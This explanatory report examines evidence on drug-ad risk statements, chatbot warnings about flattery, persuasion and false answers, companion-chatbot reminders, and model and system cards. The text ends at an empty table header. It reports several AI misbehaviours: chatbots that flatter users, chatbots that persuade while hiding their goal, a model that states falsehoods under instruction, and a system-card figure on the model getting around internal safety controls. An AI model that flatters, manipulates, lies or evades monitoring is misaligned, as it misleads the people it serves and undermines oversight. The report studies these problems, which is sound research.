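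The second trial concerned drugs for preventing heart disease and had 219 participants, according to The Doctor Will See You Now. Among participants who saw the box, 72% correctly identified how much one of the drugs reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of the control group. In the control group, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

These differences are very large, partly because ordinary ads give readers so little information. When Schwartz and Woloshin examined drug ads in popular magazines, only 13% contained any data on benefits. The law requires ads to cover "effectiveness", but the FDA interprets this as what the drug is for, not how well it works. So the trials mainly show that ordinary people can use numbers when they are given them. They are weaker evidence on whether a table is better than a well-written sentence with the same numbers.

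Schwartz and Woloshin co-founded a company, Informulary, and own shares in it, so results from other researchers are especially useful. In *Randomized Trial of Risk Information Formats in Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2011), Aikin, O'Donoghue and colleagues showed four versions of the brief summary to 300 people in shopping malls who had all been told at some point that they were overweight. They also found advantages for a facts box, similar to the panel on over-the-counter medicines.

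A newer experiment included severe risks and numbers in the ads. For *Consumer Perceptions of Safety Information in Direct-to-Consumer Print Advertisements for Alzheimer Drugs* (2024), Markell, Odouard and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American adults in late 2023. Each saw one of four ads for Altana, an invented Alzheimer's drug. Its benefits and risks came from data on lecanemab, a real Alzheimer's drug that can cause severe swelling and bleeding in the brain. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

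| What the ad contained | How effective? | How risky? | How likely to ask a doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits and common side effects, in words | 3.05 | 2.90 | 3.21 |
| The same, plus severe side effects | 2.77 | 3.38 | 2.69 |
| Benefits and common side effects, in numbers | 2.45 | 3.24 | 2.35 |
| The same, plus severe side effects | 2.45 | 3.44 | 2.22 |

In the ads that used words, adding the severe side effects raised perceived risk by about half a point and made people less interested in asking a doctor about the drug. This fits the averaging account, because adding a brain bleed to a list of common side effects raises the list's average severity.

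Among people who saw the severe side effects, those who got numbers thought the drug about as risky as those who got words did (3.44 against 3.38). But they thought it less effective (2.45 against 2.77) and were less interested in asking about it. People seem to have imagined a bigger benefit than the trial found. An ad that quantifies only the harms would not correct that impression, and neither would a rule that covers only risk statements.

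When the ad already contained numbers, adding the severe side effects made no significant difference in the main analysis, although a second analysis found higher perceived risk. Markell and colleagues acknowledge that only 16% of people completed the survey and that the results may not apply to other drugs.

When a drug advertisement doesn't give numbers, people supply their own. The FDA surveyed 1,069 consumers and 1,080 primary care doctors about phrases common in drug promotion, and people disagreed widely about how many patients out of 100 are "a few", "some" or "many".

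### What people believe before the ad starts

In research that the FDA cited in its 2023 rule, some consumers thought that companies can't advertise drugs with serious side effects, but companies can advertise any drug that they can legally sell. A viewer with this misconception could hear "heart attack" in an ad and dismiss the warning as a legal formality, assuming that the government wouldn't allow the ad if the risk were serious.

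The FDA now requires a clearer major statement, which may help some of these viewers, but the statement doesn't mention that ads for dangerous drugs are legal.

People may also read too much into a drug's approval. In *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, Wang, Davis and colleagues (2026) argue that regulators' evidence requirements have led people to believe that new drugs must make patients feel better and live longer. But fewer than a third of the new cancer drugs the FDA approved between 2006 and 2023 had evidence of improving overall survival. Wang and colleagues say patients frequently overestimate the benefits of medicines and underestimate the harms.

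A short explanation can correct some of this. In a later trial with 2,944 people, Schwartz and Woloshin added a few words about the uncertain safety of new drugs, and 53% chose an older drug over an equally effective new one, compared with 34% without the explanation. They also tested a similar note on why lowering cholesterol isn't the same as preventing heart attacks. With that note, 71% chose a drug that did prevent heart attacks, compared with 59% without it. These gains are useful, but nearly half of the people who read the first explanation still picked the newer drug.

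Disease-awareness ads can mislead viewers too. In two FDA experiments, with 2,190 and 1,621 adults who had experienced asthma or its symptoms, people saw a disease-awareness message about asthma and an ad for an asthma drug. They tended to mix up the benefits and risks described in the two. Knowing more about asthma didn't prevent this, and people who knew more were more likely to confuse the benefits. A company could therefore use a disease-awareness ad, which needs no risk statement, to make its drug look better.

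### From the questionnaire to the pharmacy

The evidence is fairly good on recall and recognition, and reasonable on comprehension and perceived risk. Hardly any of this research tracks what people do at the doctor's office or the pharmacy. The closest researchers get to measuring behaviour is asking people to make a hypothetical choice between two drugs or to say how likely they are to ask a doctor.

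The FDA cites surveys as evidence that drug ads prompt people to see a doctor. These surveys measure the effect of the whole ad, so they can't show whether the 22 seconds of risks in the middle stopped anyone with a history of strokes from taking the pill.

One commenter on the 2023 rule asked the FDA to measure what people understand after they have talked to a doctor, and whether ads improve that conversation. The request is sensible because the doctor may correct what the viewer got wrong. A company could also run two versions of its major statement in different cities and compare prescriptions. Researchers could look for changes in patients' behaviour around November 2024, when companies had to comply with the new standards. No study of either kind appears to have been published.

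Such a study would need to define success carefully. Schwartz and Woloshin note that poor communication can make people forgo drugs that would help them as well as take drugs that won't. If a frightening major statement cut Migralto prescriptions by a fifth, that would be a success only if most of the people who gave up the drug were those it could harm.

### If the narrator had to read everything

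The FDA's plan to end adequate provision could require Migralto's maker to have the whole brief summary read aloud. The short-list study predicts that viewers would then recall fewer of the serious risks and possibly recognise fewer benefits. If dilution occurs, they would also think the side effects less severe, because most of the added ones would be milder than a heart attack. On-screen text would probably help less than it did in the Distraction Study, because viewers would have to follow it for minutes instead of seconds.

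This is an extrapolation, because the longest list in the short-list study had 17 risks and a full brief summary could run to several pages. Print readers sometimes recalled more from longer risk sections, but they could read at their own pace. Joshua Oyster, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told Eglovitch that he expects opponents of the plan to argue that full summaries would make ads harder to understand. The experiments would give that argument decent support.

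The FDA has better evidence for its concern about information that the ad leaves to a website. Few people clicked the links in its own experiments, and visitors to the allergy drug's website barely looked at the risks. Some people can't easily use a website at all. When FDA researchers surveyed Americans who rarely or never go online, they found the toll-free number was the most accessible source for this group. So a company that moves a risk out of the ad should assume that most viewers will never learn of it, though reading it out as the fortieth item on a list might not help them much more.

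The evidence favours a short, carefully chosen list of risks. Jason Cober, the former FDA official, pointed Eglovitch to a 2018 study in which FDA staff concluded that telling viewers an ad doesn't include every risk "may be an effective strategy". Migralto's 22 seconds could cover the heart attack risk and which patients must not take the pill, with the same words in large type on the screen. Tiredness could be left to the website. That would leave time for two numbers, such as how many patients in 100 get migraine relief because of the drug and how many in 10,000 have a heart attack because of it.

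## Do warnings on AI systems change what users believe and do?

The experiments on drug ads mostly measured what people remembered and understood. Researchers who study AI warnings can also have people talk to a working chatbot and test whether a warning weakens its effect on them. Two teams did this on a large scale in 2026, and both preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Their results seem to conflict. A warning about flattery made people trust a chatbot less but did not reliably reduce its influence on them, while a warning about persuasion cut a chatbot's influence by about half.

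### Three banners over a flattering chatbot

Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found their responses nearly 50% more sycophantic than people's. In earlier experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became less willing to resolve it than people whose chatbot didn't flatter them.

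Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a banner could counter this. Their 2,610 participants had all been in a dispute like one the researchers described, such as one over leaving someone out or interfering in someone else's business. Each discussed their own dispute for eight turns with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to view the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

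One group saw no banner. The other three groups each saw a different banner above the chat for the whole conversation:

- **AI notice:** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Flattery warning:** a statement that the chatbot is AI, then "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- **Flattery and harm warning:** the flattery warning plus a statement that this has "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

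The table shows how each group differed from the group with no banner, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | AI notice | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | less than 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
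| Likelihood of using it again | less than 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The AI notice had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. Both explicit warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. About 57% of the people who saw no banner trusted the chatbot's morals more than the typical person who saw the flattery warning did. People felt about equally understood and cared for whichever banner they saw.

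The last two rows measure the chatbot's influence. None of those differences is statistically significant, but the warnings may still have had an effect. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 would be too small to matter. The flattery warning could have reduced people's belief that they were in the right by up to 0.19, and the longer warning by up to 0.20. The evidence for a null result is stronger for people's willingness to repair the conflict, which the longer warning could have raised by at most 0.09.

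The experiment also had no comparison group with a non-flattering chatbot, so it can't show how much the flattery influenced people or what share of that influence a banner removed. The warnings may have had a benefit that the last two rows don't show, because people who are less likely to use a flattering chatbot again will hear less flattery.

### A warning that the model may want to persuade

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand report two experiments on political persuasion with 3,208 Americans in total. Before talking with an AI model, some participants read a general warning that models can sound confident but be one-sided, can have motives beyond giving accurate information, and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate". The control group read no warning.

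In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which argued against their initial view using either facts or emotional appeals. If someone started near the middle of the scale, it argued for a randomly chosen side. Afterwards people answered four questions about housing and chose whether $100 should go to a charity that opposes gentrification or one that promotes zoning reform. On a 100-point scale that combined all five answers, people who had read the warning moved 1.81 points less than the control group.

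In the second experiment, 1,216 people each talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 questions, on subjects from gun sales to the death penalty. The general warning reduced the change in attitude by 3.23 points, just short of statistical significance. A longer version, which also included the answer the AI was instructed to argue for, reduced it by 3.50 points. The difference between the two versions could easily be chance.

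Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval: 36.8% to 59.5%). Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100, which was not a significant change. People seem to have become more careful about the conversation they were having without losing trust in AI in general.

The warning reduced the shift in attitudes by 2.06 points out of 100, which sounds less impressive than the percentage, as with Lipitor's "nearly half". Without a warning, attitudes moved by an average of 8.42 points, so the reduction was only about a quarter. Orchinik and Rand got 48% by calculating the percentage reduction separately for each topic and style of argument and then pooling the percentages. The pooled figure needn't match the ratio of the two averages. The warning clearly helped, but "about half" depends partly on how the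 averaging is done.

### Why the results differ

The results conflict partly because they are reported in different units. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's British study, attitudes after the conversation had a standard deviation of 27 points. If attitudes in the American experiments varied about as much, a reduction of 2.06 points would be about 0.08 standard deviations. The flattery warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that a "48% reduction" and a "non-significant effect" could be about the same size.

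Orchinik and Rand could more easily detect such a small effect because they measured people's attitudes before and after the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people only afterwards whether they were in the right, so pre-existing differences between people added more noise.

Units don't fully explain the different results. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's identity notice made almost no difference, but they also tested a fuller disclosure. From it, people learned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which policy it would argue for, and that it had orders not to mention this goal. People who saw this disclosure moved 6.3 points, compared with 12.6 for people who saw no disclosure, a reduction of about 0.25 standard deviations. The flattery results rule out an effect that large for either explicit warning.

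There are several possible explanations for the remaining gap, and nobody has properly tested any of them.

Reading a warning in advance may give people time to prepare. Orchinik and Rand's participants read theirs before they started, with nothing else to do, while the flattery banner sat above a chat in which people were busy describing a quarrel. But timing alone isn't enough. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed both the identity notice and the fuller disclosure on a card for at least ten seconds before the chat, then in a banner during it, and only the fuller disclosure worked. An obvious next step would be to put the flattery warning on a card like this.

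Both persuasion warnings suggested a motive, which may explain their effect better than specificity does. People may resist more when they think somebody is using the chatbot to change their mind than when they learn that it has an unfortunate tendency, such as flattery. The fuller British disclosure was very specific, but specificity can't be the whole explanation, because Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked about as well as their specific one. The flattery banner was also fairly explicit about what the chatbot might do.

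According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), the persuasion knowledge model predicts that people reinterpret a message once they recognise the tactic behind it, and a warning can prompt them to argue back. The British results fit this: people who saw the fuller disclosure reported looking for flaws in the chatbot's arguments more than people who saw only the identity notice, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about this only after measuring attitudes, so they can't show that arguing back caused the resistance.

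Flattery gives people less to dispute. If a chatbot tells a man that he had every right to shout at his sister, he has no statistic to question. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, which their banners didn't change. They also cite earlier research in which human flattery influenced its targets' behaviour even when they recognised it as insincere.

The topic of the conversation may also matter, since people may find it easier to doubt an argument about housing than praise for their own conduct. But Ibrahim and colleagues report that in a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju, warnings about sycophancy in political discussions didn't reduce the overconfidence that flattery caused. So the problem may be flattery, whatever the topic.

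In the American experiments, the chatbot usually argued against what people already thought, so anyone who heeded the warning could keep their opinion. The flattering chatbot agreed with people, so heeding the warning meant considering that they had been wrong, which is much harder.

An experiment could separate some of these explanations by having a flattering chatbot and a persuading chatbot discuss the same political question, with warnings of about the same length in the same place. If the warning about persuasion worked and the one about flattery did not, neither timing nor topic could explain the difference.

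Warnings about persuasion also have a drawback. People who saw the fuller British disclosure considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. People might react the same way to a health service that used a chatbot to explain vaccines and disclosed that it hoped to change their minds. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether their warning also weakens persuasion that helps people, such as a chatbot talking someone out of a conspiracy theory.

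### "Can make mistakes"

The most common warning on chatbots is about false answers, not flattery or persuasion. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies in their review of how people handle such answers, and several test ways to make users more careful. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed results.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three deliberately ambiguous cases. They then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, arguing for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. Half saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

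The title overstates this result. The confidence interval includes effects ranging from roughly halving the odds that a student changed a diagnosis to more than doubling them. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice only half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier research, so a warning had little reliance to reduce. Among students who kept their first diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it could mean the warning made some students think harder without changing what they did.

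A warning can also fail earlier, by not making people doubt the answer. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *AI talking science*, showed 508 Germans a chat in which an invented chatbot, ChatAI, answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. Both ratings were much more closely related to people's existing attitudes to chatbots.

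Of the participants, 55% failed a check on whether they had taken in the information about data sources, but Greussing and colleagues found no significant effect among those who passed either. The information in the chat was correct, so any doubt the disclaimer raised would have been about something true. The researchers collected the data in October 2023, when chatbots were newer to most people. The study is decent evidence that a vague disclaimer doesn't change opinions much, but it didn't measure whether anyone checked or acted on the answers.

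People can also doubt AI in general and still believe a particular false answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Spearing and colleagues in which telling people that AI is unreliable lowered their trust in it as a source but did not reduce the influence of specific false statements written by an AI. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar pattern with flattery.

Even when a warning reduces reliance on AI, people may not be better off. In an experiment by Bo and colleagues, 400 people answered logic problems and estimated numbers from images with help from a language model. A permanent disclaimer and two other interventions made people less likely to accept wrong answers in at least some conditions. But the interventions generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad, and in some conditions people became more confident after choosing badly.

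Suppose a chatbot answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly. A warning makes a user nervous, and she rejects 20 of the chatbot's answers at random. On average, she rejects two wrong answers and 18 right ones. In an experiment that counted only wrong answers, her errors from trusting the chatbot would appear to have fallen by a fifth. A good warning would have to help her identify the ten wrong answers.

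### Getting people to check

A general warning to check a chatbot's answers leaves users to decide which ones to check. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) examines how people make that decision. In the study, 199 people answered six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, and were shown a chatbot's answer to each. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants could look things up, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

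Some participants always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did, depending mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots rather than on the particular answer. The experiment didn't include a warning, but it suggests that people who never check may be hard to reach with one, while those who always check don't need it. Participants who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more if it had a warm style, so a friendly tone could weaken the effect of a warning shown below the answer.

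Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, tested a more practical prompt on 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over. Everyone saw screenshots of a chatbot answering questions about travel and sleep. Half saw answers with source labels and a short note suggesting that they check authoritative sources and consult a professional where appropriate.

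The additions had less effect at each later step. People who saw them found the chatbot slightly less trustworthy than people who didn't (5.20 against 5.39 on a seven-point scale) and said they were more likely to check the answer (4.72 against 4.41). A panel of source information was opened by 42% of those who saw the additions and 27% of the others, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the gap could have been due to chance. Both groups were about equally willing to follow the advice.

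Opening the panel is also a weak measure of checking, because the source labels had names like "authoritative source A" and didn't lead to any real source. Yu and colleagues describe the panel as a measure of curiosity, which seems right. They tested the labels and the note together, so they can't say which one made the difference.

Real sources appear to help more. Blanchard and colleagues report that in an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot cited sources, presumably because a link makes checking easier. Explanations without sources made people more likely to rely on an answer, whether it was right or wrong. A rule requiring chatbots to explain their answers could therefore increase reliance on wrong ones.

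### Telling people where a system fails

The most promising disclosure in Blanchard and colleagues' review describes the situations in which a system tends to go wrong. In work by Cabrera and colleagues, people who received such descriptions got better at spotting the AI's errors and deciding when to rely on it, in three kinds of task. These descriptions work much like contraindications in drug ads. A warning such as "Do not take Migralto if you have had a stroke" alerts the few viewers at risk and reassures the rest.

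For a chatbot, the equivalent might be "often wrong about medicine doses for small children" (an invented example). A father who asks about fever medicine would then know to check the answer, and he wouldn't need to worry about a pancake recipe. The evidence is still thin, and Blanchard and colleagues note that no study has compared how people treat risky and less risky subjects in the same experiment. Someone also has to know where the system fails, and the warning has to stay accurate when the company updates the model.

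Some failures would be hard to prevent with a warning about false answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Bean and colleagues in which three models alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their usual methods. The problem lay partly in the conversation between the person and the model. Telling people that the model can make mistakes would not help someone who had left out a symptom or misunderstood a good answer.

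### Reminding people that a companion is not human

Several of the new state laws require companion chatbots to remind users that they aren't human, in some cases every three hours. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and technology, argued in February 2026 that these reminders may not help lonely users and could harm them. Their article, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, is an opinion paper, not an experiment.

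There is a fairly strong case that reminding people a chatbot isn't human may be useless. People who form relationships with chatbots generally know this already and become attached anyway. Nearly everyone in the British persuasion study also knew it, even without a label.

The two researchers argue that reminding people a chatbot isn't human could do harm. Campos-Castillo says people may confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip at school. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder could strengthen the bond it was meant to weaken. Reminders could also make people sad. In an interview in *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo describes research on people who get real comfort from a chatbot and are unhappy because they know it is artificial. The two researchers fear that, in the most extreme cases, reminding isolated people that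 their companion exists in another reality could add to suicidal thoughts.

Each of these steps is plausible, but none shows what happens when a reminder appears on someone's screen. A person who already knows that her companion is a program may not be upset by a reminder, or her reaction may depend on the time of day. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on how to word reminders and when to send or pause them, but they don't want to abolish them.

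No published trial appears to have tested repeated reminders on people who use companion chatbots. The nearest evidence is the null result for the "AI, not human" banner in the flattery experiment. But that experiment involved one short conversation about a dispute, and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't measure loneliness or distress.

There is better evidence that chatbots can harm users. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a trial with 12,365 French adults. For 28 days, half had personal conversations with AI chatbots while the others lived as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but ended the month lonelier and less satisfied with their lives. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

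Osmonbekov doesn't mention a group that received reminders, but the same design could test them. Researchers could give one group the notice New York requires, suggest a break to another, and give a third neither. The comparison would be useful because California requires operators to give known minors both messages. Suggesting that a teenager call a friend might help her even if telling her that the chatbot isn't human does nothing. The trial would need careful supervision, given what Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear, but companies are already sending the reminders without a trial.

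### The hundredth time

Nearly all of this evidence comes from studies in which people saw a warning once, often while researchers were paying them to concentrate. Real users see the same warning every day and may stop noticing it, an effect psychologists call habituation. The trade group CCIA complained of this as alert fatigue.

The complaint is reasonable, but hardly any direct evidence supports it for AI warnings. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, reports signs of "banner blindness" in a survey of 52 people. They read short passages of advice about finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer in different places or none, and rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. For the AI passages, the ratings were 3.11 out of 5 with a banner at the top and 3.12 with no disclaimer.

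Those figures can't show habituation, because Todkar didn't test what happens as people see a warning more often. They also raise doubts about the question, since people gave a middling score to the influence of a disclaimer that wasn't there. Similarly, 29.5% of people in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's no-label group said afterwards that they had seen a label. Asking people whether they saw a familiar warning, or whether it affected them, is not a reliable way to find out.

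Todkar found that some participants took a disclaimer as evidence that the AI was honest about its limits, and one said it increased their confidence in the information. This deserves a larger study, because if many people react this way, a frank warning could make them trust a system more than they should. Ibrahim and colleagues found that explicit warnings about flattery lowered trust, so the effect may depend on whether a warning discloses a modest weakness or a more embarrassing one.

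No published trial appears to have followed people through weeks of AI warnings, or to have compared commercial chatbot users who saw a warning with those who didn't. Blanchard and colleagues say that field studies of how people respond to false answers are rare. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their disclosure, the most effective one covered here, may weaken as people get used to it. People who stop reading a familiar warning might still remember its message, or they might forget that too.

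An AI company could test this fairly cheaply by showing half of its new users the usual disclaimer and the other half a warning that appears only with risky questions, such as those about medicine doses. It could then count how often each group opened a source, asked a follow-up question or corrected the chatbot in the first and tenth weeks. If the usual disclaimer lost its effect by the tenth week but the occasional warning did not, regulators would have good reason to require fewer warnings and set stricter rules for when they appear.

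## Do model cards inform anyone, or do they become boilerplate?

A warning on a chatbot's screen has room for a sentence or two, so a company that wants to explain where its model fails, and how often, needs a longer document. For most models this is a model card, and for the best-known ones a system card. Few chatbot users will ever open either. The case for requiring these documents is that specialists will read them and protect everyone else, which works only if the documents contain specific information and someone uses it.

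### The original two pages

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record, because they were worried about models that work well for some people and badly for others. Commercial face recognition systems had failed to detect Joy Buolamwini's face when she was a graduate student at MIT. She and other researchers later showed that computer vision systems make more errors on some groups, such as darker-skinned women, than on others.

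An average score can hide this kind of failure. Suppose a face detector finds 873 of 900 lighter-skinned faces and 77 of 100 darker-skinned ones. Its overall score is 95%, but it misses 3% of the first group and 23% of the second. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to publish both miss rates.

Their card has nine sections:

- model details, such as who made the model, when, and which version it is
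- intended use, including uses the developer advises against
- factors that may affect performance, such as skin type or lighting
- metrics, meaning how the developer measured performance
- evaluation data, which the developer used for testing
- training data
- quantitative analyses, with results for each group and for combinations of groups
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

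The intended-use section of a model card is the part most like a drug label. Mitchell and colleagues modelled its list of unsuitable uses on the warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples works like a contraindication: "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word).

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed cards for several kinds of reader. Engineers could use a card to choose a model, organisations to decide whether to adopt one, and policymakers to see how a system might fail. People harmed by a model could use its card to seek a remedy. It is hard to meet all these needs in two pages.

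The model card scheme was also voluntary. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a developer might be unable to describe its training data and shouldn't have to reveal proprietary methods. They hoped companies would fill in the cards because informed customers could then pick the right model. The proposal didn't assign anyone to check the answers.

### Two hundred pages about Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, is more than 210 pages long. Fable is the version for the general public, and Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted customers. Anthropic replaced both models in November, but the September card is a good example of what a leading company now publishes.

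The table shows roughly how many pages each subject gets.

| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks, such as weapons and automated AI research | 31 |
| Hacking ability | 14 |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias | 18 |
| Safety when the model acts on a computer | 13 |
| Alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as intended, and honesty | 49 |
| The model's own welfare | 27 |
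| Capabilities | 40 |

A buyer who wants to know how often the model makes things up has to turn to page 122 to find about a page on factual hallucinations. The tests on suicide and self-harm start on page 66 and run for about three pages. Both sections would interest far more of Anthropic's customers than the 27 pages on the model's welfare.

The summary at the front is four pages long and surprisingly frank. Anthropic reports that the model declines to answer factual questions from memory less often than the previous Mythos, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. A law firm could use that information, because it means staff should check the answers more carefully. The company also reports that the model is "less honest under pressure" than recent Claude models. If a business that deploys the model tells it to assert something false, it complies more often than they do when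 it judges the lie to be fairly harmless. Customers of that business would probably like to know this, but they have no reason to look for it in Anthropic's system card.

Other features make the card hard to use for buying decisions. In the summary, Anthropic compares the model's safety mostly with earlier Claude models, so a hospital choosing between two companies' models doesn't learn which is safer. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It also ran some of them on Mythos, although most customers get Fable. The card makes clear which version each test used, but a hurried reader could still mistake one version's figure for the other's.

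### Where the law requires a document

System cards began as a voluntary practice, but California now requires part of their content. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. A company that releases a new model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a report on the model's intended uses, its languages and any restrictions on its use. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any role that outside evaluators played. They may put all this in a system card. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

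The risk assessments that SB 53 requires have little to do with the ordinary risks of using a chatbot. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. That definition would not cover flattery, emotional dependence, or a chatbot giving a thousand parents the wrong dose of fever medicine on separate evenings.

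The European Union's AI Act covers more models but directs most of the information to specialists. Since August 2025, it has required companies that release new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give businesses that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The public gets a summary of the training data. The European Commission has been able to fine companies over these duties since August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to document older models. Anthropic lists both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for these models among the rules it follows.

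HTI-1, an American rule on health software, comes closest to the original model card. Hospitals use predictive tools to estimate, for example, which patients are developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Since January 2025, companies that want federal certification for health-record software have had to let its users see 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. These include what the tool is for, when not to use it and how well it did in tests. A doctor who gets a sepsis alert for a pregnant patient could, in principle, check whether the developer had tested the tool on pregnant women.

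In December 2025 HHS, the FDA's parent department, proposed removing this requirement as part of a plan to deregulate health software. The change would let software companies tell doctors less about predictive tools, even though HHS had demanded fuller lists of risks in drug ads three months earlier. Doctors are much better placed to use such information than television viewers are.

### Measuring boilerplate

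Boilerplate is standard wording that gives no specific information about a product. Anyone can check a document for it by counting at least three things, though people often rely on a general impression instead.

A model card can fail to inform readers because the developer hasn't filled it in, for example when the limitations section is blank or says only "more information needed".

Repetition is another sign of boilerplate. Suppose a company publishes cards for two models, each with 20 sentences on limitations, and 18 of those sentences are identical. Only two sentences in the second card could then describe anything new. Some repetition is useful. Every nutrition label has the same headings, which lets shoppers compare two cereals, but the numbers under the headings differ.

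The third is the absence of numbers. Anthropic's September card includes the sentence "Output quality varies by language", which could appear in any rival's card. Anthropic also reports there that the model got around safety controls inside the company in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that its systems monitored. A competitor would have to run its own count to make a similar statement.

Ordinary model cards do badly on the first test. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues examined about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About three-quarters of the cards included some information on training, but only around one in six had a section on limitations, and a similar share covered evaluation. An earlier study, *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), also found a substantial gap between what Mitchell and colleagues proposed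 and what developers wrote.

These results are a few years old, and most of the models on Hugging Face come from small teams and hobbyists, so the results aren't a good guide to the largest companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is more relevant because it scores big developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the fall comes from tougher questions and the addition of secretive companies, so it doesn't prove that the same companies became less open. The gap between 95 and 14 is more informative, because it shows how much a company can disclose when it wants to. But the index doesn't measure whether anyone reads the disclosures.

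Anthropic's system cards leave few fields empty and include numbers. Anthropic also corrects them, which companies rarely do with text they expect nobody to read. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 in June, the company fixed several charts that had the wrong model's name on them.

Repetition is harder to judge. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes long commentaries on model cards, explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that after writing so many he now concentrates on what is new, which suggests that much of the content is repeated. A computer could quickly count the repeated sentences, and a regulator could require companies to mark what has changed since the last card.

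The complaint that model cards become boilerplate fits many small developers' cards, which are thin or half empty. The best system cards are full of specific facts, but few buyers would find the ones they need.

### Whether readers can use them

A shorter document might solve this. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Impact Assessment Card*. They designed a one-page card that shows an AI system's risks, benefits and data in plain words, with a colour-coded risk level in the corner, and compared it with a conventional report that covered the same topics in more detail.

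Their 235 participants, all US residents, were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts (people whose legal work involves reviewing AI systems) and 105 members of the public. Each read about two invented supermarket systems, one that recognises customers' faces at the checkout and one that reads number plates in the car park. They got the card for one system and the report for the other. After reading each document, they wrote an email for or against the system. The experts and developers wrote to an ethics committee, and the public wrote to whoever had installed the system. Two of the researchers then scored the emails without knowing which document the writer had used. Scores ran from 1, for a vague email that could have been about any AI system, to 5, for one with a clear recommendation and a range of specific arguments.

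| Group | Email score with report | Email score with card | Time with report | Time with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
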